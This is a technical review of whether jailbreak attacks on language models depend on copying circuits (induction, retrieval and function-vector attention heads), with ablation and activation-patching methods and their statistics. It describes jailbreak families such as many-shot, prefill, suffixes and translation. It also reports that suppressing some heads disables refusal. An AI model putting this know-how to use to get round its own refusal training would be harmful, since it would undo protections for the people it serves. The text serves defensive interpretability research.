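# Jailbreaks and the copying circuits of language models

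## Background on attention heads, refusal and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) judged that language models remain vulnerable to many of the known techniques.

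Language models contain small units called attention heads, some of which find earlier text in the prompt and copy or reuse it. One well-known jailbreak consists almost entirely of invented exchanges for the model to imitate, in which an assistant answers harmful questions. It is therefore plausible that the copying heads help the jailbreak work. If jailbreaks do rely on these heads, a developer might make refusals harder to break by removing or weakening a few of them. Whether that would work depends on what else the heads do.

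### Continuing text one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The model produces all its answers this way, including refusals such as "I can't help with that."

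*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts with the simplest case, a model with no layers. This model predicts the next token from the current token alone, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". To do better, a model needs information from earlier in the text, which attention heads bring in.

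### The residual stream and the attention head

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This is the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token itself and then passes through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3), each of which adds to it twice. The layer's attention heads add information from other positions, and then a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds the result of a computation on that position alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write this as

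$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream between the two additions. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Every head and MLP adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus all of their contributions. A later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

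An attention head does its part in two steps. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by one learned matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. At each position $j$ up to and including $i$, it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. It then compares the query with every key and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

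Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. It is often 64 or 128, while the residual stream of a large model has thousands of dimensions. The query and key matrices determine where the head reads. The value and output matrices determine what it takes from there and what it writes to the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable, so two heads can read from the same place and write quite different things.

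An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" puts most of its attention on the position of "sat" and writes a vector that makes "sat" more likely to come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that such heads also support much of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task or pattern from the prompt without any change to the model's weights. Retrieval heads similarly copy a needed piece of text from far back in the context into the answer. The term "copying heads" covers both kinds.

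Attention heads add their outputs independently, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution and let the rest of the model run. To do this, called ablation, the researcher sets the head's output to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Most of the evidence about heads and jailbreaks comes from ablation.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an experiment on copying in GPT-2 small, an old model with 144 heads. The prompts contained a block of random tokens that appeared twice. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so any advantage in predicting the second block comes from copying the first. Freezing the outputs of one group of 30 heads destroyed 94.7% of that advantage, while freezing matched random groups destroyed a median of 1.9%. The five heads in the group that behaved most plainly like induction heads accounted for only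 60.8%, and most of the others had almost no effect when ablated singly. A researcher who ablates only the obvious copying heads may therefore find a modest effect and wrongly conclude that copying matters little.

### Where refusal comes from

Developers train an assistant in stages, which NIST illustrates with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of raw internet text. Developers then train it, still on next-token prediction, on a much smaller set of example answers. Finally, they collect human comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that this second model scores highly. The assistant learns to refuse harmful requests mainly in these later stages, after the network has already learned to continue whatever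 text it is given.

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to this training history. Pretraining gives the model a strong tendency to continue text coherently. Alignment training tries to redirect that tendency into a refusal when the request is harmful, but some prompts make the model continue anyway. By ablating heads in two models of about seven billion parameters, they found safety heads, whose removal makes harmful compliance more likely, and continuation heads, whose removal makes it less likely in jailbreaks that begin the answer. Continuation heads are identified by their effect on attack success, so they may or may not be copying heads.

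Refusal is also reflected in the residual stream. Researchers can steer a model towards or away from refusing by moving the stream along a single direction, called the refusal direction. Barez and colleagues caution that a model may also represent refusal in other ways.

### What counts as a jailbreak

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. An attacker takes a harmful prompt $P_{\mathrm{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse and applies a transformation $T$ to get a new prompt, $P_j = T(P_{\mathrm{harm}})$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, either a person or a program, decides that the response fulfils the intent of the original prompt. The judge does not see the transformed prompt, which may look nothing like the original.

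Four families of jailbreak matter here:

- Many-shot jailbreaks place many examples of harmful compliance before the real request.
- Prefill jailbreaks supply the opening of a compliant answer, and the model continues it.
- Optimised suffixes are strings that a search algorithm finds and the attacker appends to the request, usually chosen to make an agreeable opening more likely.
- Rewording and role-play change how the request is put, for instance by moving it into the past tense, translating it or assigning the model a persona.

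Xu and colleagues exclude prefilling from their threat model because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour, and they regard prefilling as external manipulation. Deng and colleagues count it as a jailbreak. It would be odd to exclude prefilling from a study of copying, because the attack consists of text for the model to continue.

NIST sorts the manual techniques by why they work. Some set one of the model's trained abilities against its safety training. For example, an instruction to begin with an affirmative phrase exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions, and role-play exploits its ability to adopt a character. Other techniques, such as encoding a request or translating it into a less common language, move the request outside the range of the safety training while the model can still understand it. These attacks may simply fail to trigger a refusal.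 There is no obvious reason they would need extra copying, so findings about many-shot jailbreaks may not apply to translated ones.

The usual measure of a jailbreak is attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that the common version counts an attack as successful on a request if any of up to $K$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works on 1% of attempts therefore scores about 60% when given ninety attempts.

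An attack's measured success rate depends even more on how the answers are scored. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and scored them in three ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by a keyword test, which checks only that stock refusal phrases are absent, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. They looked at 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

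Ablating attention heads can change the measured success rate of jailbreaks without changing the model's tendency to refuse. If an ablation damages a model so badly that it produces nonsense, a keyword test will probably record more successful attacks, because nonsense contains no refusal phrases, while a judge that looks for useful content will record fewer.

### Three claims about copying heads

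The suspicion about copying heads dates from 2024, when Anil, Durmus and colleagues hypothesised in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that the attack relies on mechanisms similar to those of in-context learning. They based this on similar curves, since adding examples makes harmful answers more likely in much the same way as it improves performance on harmless tasks. They also showed that simplified models of induction heads can generate curves of that shape, but left the test in real models to later work. Anthropic's plain-language account, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says the attack can be seen as a special case of in-context learning. That reading is reasonable, but quite different mechanisms can produce similar curves. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still described the specific mechanism as unexplained.

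"Jailbreaks use the copying heads" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim is that copying heads are necessary, meaning that they are active when a jailbreak works and the jailbreak fails without them. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the fraction of a behaviour that disappears under ablation. If an attack succeeds on 80% of requests before ablation and 20% after, the score is $1 - 20/80 = 0.75$. They also recommend ablating random sets of components of the same size, since any damage might reduce the behaviour as much.

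Special dependence requires the jailbreak to rely on these heads more than ordinary compliance does. Barez and colleagues' specificity score divides the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on that behaviour and a set of controls. Suppose the same ablation cuts the jailbreak's success by 60 points and also cuts the model's success at answering harmless questions from 80% to 20%. The score is then $60/120 = 0.5$, and the heads matter no more to the jailbreak than to harmless questions. If harmless answers lose only 5 points, the score rises to $60/65$, or about 0.92. Short factual questions may hardly need copying heads, so using them as the only controls can make the ablation look more selective than it is.

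A defender needs the strongest claim, safe removal, which holds that a developer can remove or weaken the heads without comparable harm to ordinary use. Ordinary use includes quoting a contract accurately, following a format shown in three examples and keeping a variable name consistent across a long program, all of which plausibly draw on copying. Anil and colleagues wrote that if the circuits behind the attack also underlie in-context learning in general, protecting against the attack without compromising that ability "may prove challenging".

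A component can be necessary for a jailbreak and still be unsafe to remove. Almost any fluent answer, harmful or harmless, needs general-purpose components, so an ablation that stops a jailbreak may only have disabled one of these. Similarly, removing the fuel pump from every car in a city would stop bank robbers from driving away, but it would also stop everyone else from driving. A speed limiter would be more promising, since getaways depend on speed more than ordinary trips do, but it would also slow ambulances.

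Some head-level results look better, though the heads involved are not known to be copying heads. *ASGuard* (2025) traced the heads involved in an attack that rewords a request into the past tense. Ablating them lowered attack success by 4 to 13%, against 1 to 2% for the same number of random heads. This is evidence that the heads contribute to the attack, but the attack mostly survives without them. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), completely ablating carefully selected heads reduced compliance with jailbreaks while mostly preserving benign behaviour, as safe removal requires. Turning heads down had weak and inconsistent effects. Both studies picked heads for their part in the attack, so neither shows whether a defender could get the same result by starting from the copying heads.

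On a rival account, a jailbreak works by disabling refusal and doesn't need to drive copying. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that suppressing the contribution of 62 heads in Llama-3-70B raised the success rate of harmful requests from about 6% to over 97%, with no jailbreak prompt involved. This shows that disabling refusal inside the network can work, but not that attackers' prompts work that way. A model that no longer refuses also still has to write the harmful answer, using the same machinery it uses for other text. Copying heads could therefore pass a necessity test on a jailbreak that never targeted them.

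## How models copy and retrieve text from their context

Researchers understand well how induction heads copy text. Models also use earlier text in other ways, some of which involve no copying. A jailbreak experiment that removes one mechanism may therefore leave the others working.

### The induction circuit

An induction head can't work alone. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position what the preceding token was. The two together make up the induction circuit. Suppose a model has read five tokens:

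*fig lamp nine coat fig*

The circuit makes "lamp" the likelier sixth token, in three steps:

1. At position 2, the previous-token head attends to position 1 and adds a vector representing "fig" to the residual stream. Position 2 now carries two facts: its own token is "lamp", and the token before it was "fig". The head does the same job at every later position.
2. At position 5, the induction head computes a query from the current token, "fig". Its keys depend on the records left by the previous-token head, so the best match is position 2, the one place where the record reads "fig".
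3. The induction head takes the token's own identity, "lamp", from position 2 and writes a vector to position 5 that raises the probability of "lamp".

In symbols, let $e(\cdot)$ be the part of the residual stream that represents a position's own token and $p(\cdot)$ the part written by the previous-token head. Ignoring everything else in the stream, $x_2 = e(\text{lamp}) + p(\text{fig})$ and $x_5 = e(\text{fig}) + p(\text{coat})$. The term that decides the match is

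$$q_5 \cdot k_2 \approx \big(W_Q\, e(\text{fig})\big) \cdot \big(W_K\, p(\text{fig})\big)$$

Training has shaped the two matrices so that this product is large when the two tokens match and small when they differ. The head therefore attends to "lamp" rather than to the earlier "fig", which has no "fig" before it.

If the model produces "lamp", the same steps then favour "nine", and so on through the passage. Olsson and colleagues stress that this is a general rule and not a table of memorised word pairs, so it works on sequences that did not appear in training. It needs two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so single-layer models have no induction heads.

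### Measuring induction

To find induction heads, researchers use the same kind of prompt as in the GPT-2 small experiment, a block of random tokens that appears twice. The usual induction score is the head's average attention, during the second block, to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write it for a block of $s$ tokens as

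$$\text{induction score}(h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{(h)}_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A^{(h)}_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from position $s+i$ to position $i+1$. With a block of five tokens, the second copy begins at position 6, and the relevant attention runs from position 6 to 2, from 7 to 3, from 8 to 4 and from 9 to 5. If those four weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the score is $3.2/4 = 0.8$.

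This score measures only where a head attends, not what it outputs. In an ordinary one-billion-parameter model that Şahin and colleagues trained, two of the ten highest-scoring heads made the repeated token less likely. Olsson and colleagues' definition is stricter because it also requires the head to raise that token's probability. A study that selects heads by attention alone may therefore include a few that work against copying.

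### Retrieval heads and the needle test

Much useful copying starts without a repeated token. When someone pastes in a long report and asks for the date of a meeting, for example, the model has to use the meaning of the question to find the right sentence. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a needle-in-a-haystack test to look for the heads that do this. They inserted a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by reproducing that sentence.

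A head gets credit for a needle token if, as the model generates that token, the head's strongest attention falls on the same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for 7 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.7. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model and counted any head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head. Only about 3 to 6% of heads met this threshold in models from four families. When the researchers masked the highest-scoring heads, the models still wrote fluently but often made up the answer.

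The retrieval score partly overlaps with the induction score by construction. Once the model has produced the first token of the needle, each further token is one that followed the current token earlier in the text, and induction heads attend to such tokens. An ordinary induction head could therefore get a high retrieval score without helping to find the needle. The test identifies heads that take part in copying a passage, but it can't by itself show whether they also help find it.

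Wu and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained further, including for chat. The retrieval scores of a base model's heads correlated above 0.8 with those in its further-trained versions. The heads that copy text thus seem to form before a model learns to refuse, and later training seems to leave them largely the same. However, these models date from 2023 and early 2024, and their developers did far less training after pretraining than developers do now.

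The number of retrieval heads depends on the model and on the threshold used to identify them. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, kept the threshold at 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it to 0.05 for Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. They masked the retrieval heads to generate worse answers, then trained the intact model to prefer its normal answers to these. On long-context tasks at 128,000 tokens, Llama's average score rose from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.0 when they masked random heads instead. Qwen3's rose from 44.7 to 45.6, slightly less than with random masking. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between the models to retrieval being concentrated in a small set of heads in Llama and spread more widely in Qwen3. A short list of heads therefore captures less of the mechanism in a model like Qwen3.

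### The active heads change with every token

Averaging a head's score over hundreds of tests can hide how much it changes from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used Wu and colleagues' criterion to score each head 1 or 0 at every generated token, and tracked the scores through the answer. The needles were random identifier strings, which the models could not have memorised.

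In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were retrieving at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at some point. Lin and colleagues measured this turnover with the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads active at both of two steps divided by the number active at either. It averaged 0.28 between consecutive tokens, so if 13 heads are active at each token, only about 6 are active at both. The similarity between the active heads and a fixed list of the 20 best retrieval heads was also low, at 0.35. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across the five models they studied.

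They then masked the heads that were active at each step, which damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. Other heads, including many from the list, compensated only partly. With 20 of the active heads masked at each step, accuracy on the needle test fell from 100% to zero.

The comparison somewhat favours the changing set. Lin and colleagues ran each step once to find the heads that attended to the token the model was about to output, then masked those heads and ran the step again. Over a whole answer, this masks many more distinct heads than a fixed list of the same length. Fixed lists are also still useful in practice. In a question-answering test that used five heads to select the passages shown to the model, the changing heads scored 0.56 and the fixed ones 0.51 in Llama-3.1-8B, on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. In three other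 models the gap was under 0.02, and in the smallest Llama the fixed heads won. Still, ablating a fixed list of the top 20 retrieval heads could leave a jailbreak's copying partly intact, just as ablating only the obvious induction heads left some copying intact in GPT-2 small.

### Copying meanings as well as tokens

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads in large models do more than copy text verbatim. The heads might also match a word to a similar earlier word, or to its translation, and then promote something similar to what followed it. Later work supports the idea that models copy meanings, but attributes much of this copying to different heads.

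In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) separated heads that copy token by token from heads that carry whole words. They used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is due to appear again, a token-copying head should promote only "w", while a head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later. They tested this with activation patching, taking each head's output from a prompt with a repeated passage and inserting it into a prompt without the repetition. The heads that raised the probability of the second token, which they called concept induction heads, had little overlap with the best token-copying heads in all four models they studied.

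Ablation also separated the two groups of heads. Without the token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still copy English words and translate. Without the concept heads, it got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy verbatim. The split was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, an older research model. With 32 token-copying heads ablated, models asked to repeat a passage tended to paraphrase it, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single line. A model that can no longer copy verbatim can therefore still pass on the content of a text.

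Models can also match whole sentences by meaning. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 and Falcon models of up to 70 billion parameters, using prompts in which a few labelled sentences precede an unlabelled one. They found that the model builds a representation of each sentence at the token just before its label, often a colon, and that attention heads then copy this representation to the label's position. At the final sentence, other heads find the labels attached to similar sentences and copy them. This is an induction circuit that matches similar meanings instead of identical tokens.

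### Heads that encode the task

Even when the matching is loose, copying can only supply an answer that is in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model answers "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the examples. Researchers call such tasks abstractive, and tasks whose answer is in the prompt extractive. For an abstractive task, the model has to infer the task from the examples, then draw on what it already knows.

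Function vector heads help with the first part. A function vector head's output encodes which task the examples demonstrate, not a token to copy. To find these heads, researchers first average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task. They then take prompts whose example answers have been shuffled, so that the examples no longer reveal the task, and replace the head's output with the average. The function vector score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

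$$S_{FV}(h) = P\big(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\; h := \bar{h}_{\text{task}}\big) - P\big(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}\big)$$

If the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.05 after shuffled examples, and 0.20 when the head's output is replaced with its average output for the capitals task, the head's score on that prompt is the difference, 0.15.

Translation experiments by Feucht and colleagues show that models copy a word's meaning and represent the task to perform on it largely through different attention heads. When they moved the outputs of concept induction heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model tended to produce the Spanish prompt's word, but in Chinese. When they moved the outputs of function vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the German prompt's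 word and gave it in English. The separation is not perfect, since in both Llama models the top concept induction head was also the top function vector head.

### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models with only attention layers, but medium and correlational for large models. Part of the correlational evidence was that induction heads formed early in training, in the same short period in which in-context learning improved sharply.

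In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head as each type and took the top 2% on each score as the heads of that type. They then ablated between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten worked examples in each prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to choose the function vector heads.

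Ablating function vector heads reduced accuracy much more than ablating induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. But ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, so induction heads seem to play a substantial role.

Much of that harm came from an overlap between induction heads and function vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap, and in the other five only 5 to 15% of them did. Yet a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads. Ablating the top 10% by induction score removes about 102 heads, which may well include half or more of the 20 function vector heads. If accuracy then falls, a researcher may blame the loss of copying when the model has actually lost its representation of the task.

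Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while sparing the top 2% of heads in the other group. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing function vector heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. In the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally, which may be one reason earlier work on small models gave induction heads so much credit.

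A difference in measurement explains more of the disagreement. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that in most of their models this improvement depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. Long texts repeat names and phrases, so copying helps a model predict later tokens even if it does little to identify a task.

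In saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, and these fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change from function vectors to induction. They suggest that induction may be a step toward the more complex function vector mechanism, though they also consider that some heads may do both jobs.

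Models still depend on induction heads when they can predict a sequence only from patterns in the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of this kind with synthetic token sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

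Function vector heads may not account for all of the remainder either. In *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that examples work partly by removing irrelevant information. Given "Donald Trump, label:" with no examples, a model might answer "President" when the user wanted "Male". Examples suppress the representations of answers to other tasks. The researchers identified "denoising heads" that do this and found them largely independent of induction heads. Ablating the denoising heads reduced accuracy substantially, and almost to zero when the correct label was missing from the examples.

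### Training a model that barely copies

Yin and Steinhardt's ablations show what a trained model relies on, but not whether it needed induction heads to develop its abilities. Şahin and colleagues tested this by changing the training process, with a method they call HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

With HAPAX, the training loss excludes every token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. In "the cat sat down and the cat ran", the second "cat" doesn't count because "the cat" has already appeared, but "ran" does count. The model still reads all the text, but training doesn't reward it for copying the excluded tokens. Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from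 the loss.

After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3%. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so learning from fewer tokens didn't cause the HAPAX model's loss of copying. During training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads scored above 80% for induction at least once, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

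The HAPAX model did almost as well as the ordinary model on abstractive tasks, averaging 19.5% across 34 tasks compared with 20.6%. Şahin and colleagues then removed any example that shared its answer with the final question, so that copying could not help. The ordinary model fell to 15.1%, while the HAPAX model scored 22.1%. Function vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and its performance on abstractive tasks still depended on them. The HAPAX model did worse on extractive tasks. When picking the first of three listed items, for instance, it scored 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

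The ordinary model's results on one task show how easily copying can be mistaken for understanding. It classified the sentiment of a sentence correctly 64.6% of the time, but only 2.7% when no example in the prompt had the correct label. Part of this drop is an artefact of the task having only two labels, since removing the correct one means every example has the wrong one. Even so, a model with a firm grasp of the task would not have followed the examples so completely.

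HAPAX weakens the idea that models need induction heads to form suddenly before they can learn tasks from examples. It doesn't rule out a smaller role for these heads, since the HAPAX model could still copy to some extent. A stricter version, which also excluded near-identical tokens, suppressed copying further and did worse on abstractive tasks overall, though it also discarded more useful training signal. The models were small by current standards and poor at many of the tasks in absolute terms. A run at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

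Two of Şahin and colleagues' failed attempts also suggest that copying is hard to train out of a model, because training restores it as long as it helps to predict the text. In one, they penalised the attention pattern that defines induction heads. The pattern weakened, but the model learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position and kept copying. In the other, they reset any head whose induction score rose too high, and a small model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as it would otherwise have had.

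### What this means for jailbreaks

"The copying circuitry" is therefore several mechanisms, and a jailbreak could use only some of them. The examples in a many-shot jailbreak don't contain the answer to the attacker's real question, so the harmful content has to come from the model's own knowledge, although induction heads could copy the form of the earlier answers, such as an agreeable opening. In that respect the attack looks more like naming Egypt's capital than repeating a random string. If the model learns a task from the examples, roughly "answer whatever the user asks", function vector heads are at least as plausible a mechanism as copying heads.

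Ablating the wrong heads could mislead in either direction. Ablating only pure induction heads might leave the jailbreak intact even if it worked entirely through in-context learning. Ablating a broader set of heads by induction score might stop the jailbreak by removing function vector heads, which would wrongly suggest that copying was responsible. A prefill jailbreak need not contain any worked examples, so even a firm result about many-shot prompts would not establish how prefill jailbreaks work. Yin and Steinhardt also ranked the heads using harmless tasks and 12 models without refusal training. Their ranking is a reason to test function vector heads in jailbreaks, but it is not yet evidence that jailbreaks use them.

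## What would show that a jailbreak uses the copying circuit

To test whether a jailbreak uses the copying heads, a researcher scores every head for copying, finds the heads that carry the jailbreak's effect, checks whether the two sets overlap more than chance predicts, and then ablates the copying heads to see what changes. The scoring has to come first because otherwise the researcher can easily choose a definition of copying that fits whichever heads carry the effect.

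### Scoring the heads on harmless text

The researcher runs the induction and retrieval tests on every head, using repeated random tokens and harmless documents. This identifies copying heads independently of the jailbreak. If any head that attends to earlier answers in a many-shot prompt counted as a copying head, the jailbreak would involve copying heads by definition.

The researcher should score function vector heads separately at this stage, since they also tend to score fairly high for induction. All the thresholds should be fixed before the researcher looks at any jailbreak data, because with a loose enough threshold, almost any group of heads will contain some copying heads.

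### Finding the heads that carry the jailbreak

Attention patterns are a poor guide to which heads make a jailbreak work. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, the text wrapped around a harmful request consistently drew attention, but it did so equally whether or not the model complied. Activation patching is better because it tests the effect of a head's output.

The researcher chooses two prompts that are as similar as possible, a jailbreak that the model complies with and a prompt that it refuses, and saves every attention head's output on the refused prompt. The researcher then runs the jailbreak with one head's output replaced by its saved output. If the model moves back towards refusing, that head carried part of the jailbreak's effect. The researcher repeats this for each head and ranks the heads by how far each replacement moves the model towards refusing.

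To measure the movement, let $m$ be the model's raw score (its logit) for the first token of an agreeable answer minus its logit for the first token of a refusal. The patching effect of head $h$ is

$$E(h) = \frac{m_{\text{jailbreak}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{jailbreak}} - m_{\text{refused}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the refused run's preference. If $m$ is 4 in the jailbreak run, −6 in the refused run and 1 after patching, the effect is $3/10$, or 0.3. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend logit differences over probabilities, partly because probabilities can hide heads that work against the answer.

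A patch can also break the output and make both openings unlikely. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, therefore counts a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. A jailbreak study could use the same rule with agreeable and refusing openings.

Deng and colleagues used a well-matched pair of prompts, which differed only in whether a phrase inviting continuation sat inside the user's message or after it. Instead of logits for two tokens, they compared the model's whole probability distribution over next tokens:

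$$\Delta(h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{refused}} \,\|\, P_{\text{jailbreak}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{refused}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, most heads had little effect, but a few stood out, particularly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. However, the formula only makes sense if the experiment put outputs from the refused run into the jailbreak run, and the paper describes the reverse. Under the procedure it describes, a head with no effect would get the highest possible score.

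*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why patching in both directions is useful. Putting a head's output from the refused run into the jailbreak run tests whether its original output was necessary for compliance. Putting its output from the jailbreak run into the refused run tests whether that output is sufficient for compliance. If either of two heads can produce compliance alone, replacing one head's output in the jailbreak run changes nothing because the other still works, but inserting either head's jailbreak output into the refused run produces compliance. If the jailbreak needs both heads, replacing either output prevents compliance, but inserting only one does not produce it. A researcher who patches one head at a time in only one direction can therefore miss heads that matter.

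Path patching changes one head's output and lets the change reach only a chosen target, such as one later head or the final output. This could show whether a copying head promotes an agreeable opening directly or by weakening a later head that supports refusal. Ordinary patching can't separate these two mechanisms because it lets the change spread through every later layer.

The choice of prompts also determines which heads the method can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the original sentence in Italian finds components that deal with the language. For a many-shot jailbreak, a better comparison than a bare harmful request is a prompt with the same number of examples in which the invented assistant refuses. The bare request differs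 from the jailbreak in length and format as well as content. Even the better comparison misses any copying head that contributes equally to both runs.

### Comparing the overlap with chance

Suppose the first two steps identify 50 copying heads and 30 jailbreak heads in a model with 1,024 heads, and nine heads are in both sets. If the sets were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

$$\frac{|C|\,|J|}{N} = \frac{50 \times 30}{1024} \approx 1.5$$

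where $|C|$ and $|J|$ are the sizes of the two sets and $N$ is the number of heads that could have been in either. The chance of nine or more shared heads comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

$$P(\text{overlap} \ge 9) = \sum_{k=9}^{30} \frac{\binom{50}{k}\binom{N-50}{30-k}}{\binom{N}{30}}$$

With $N = 1024$, this is about 0.000005, or one in 200,000.

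But heads of a given kind tend to cluster at certain depths. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, found most induction heads in the early-middle layers. If both sets come from the same 12 layers, which contain 384 heads, the expected overlap is about 3.9 heads, and the chance of nine or more is about one in 115. That is still fairly surprising, but about 1,700 times as likely as in the first calculation. A researcher who tried 20 independent combinations of jailbreak and threshold would have roughly a one in six chance of seeing such an overlap at least once.

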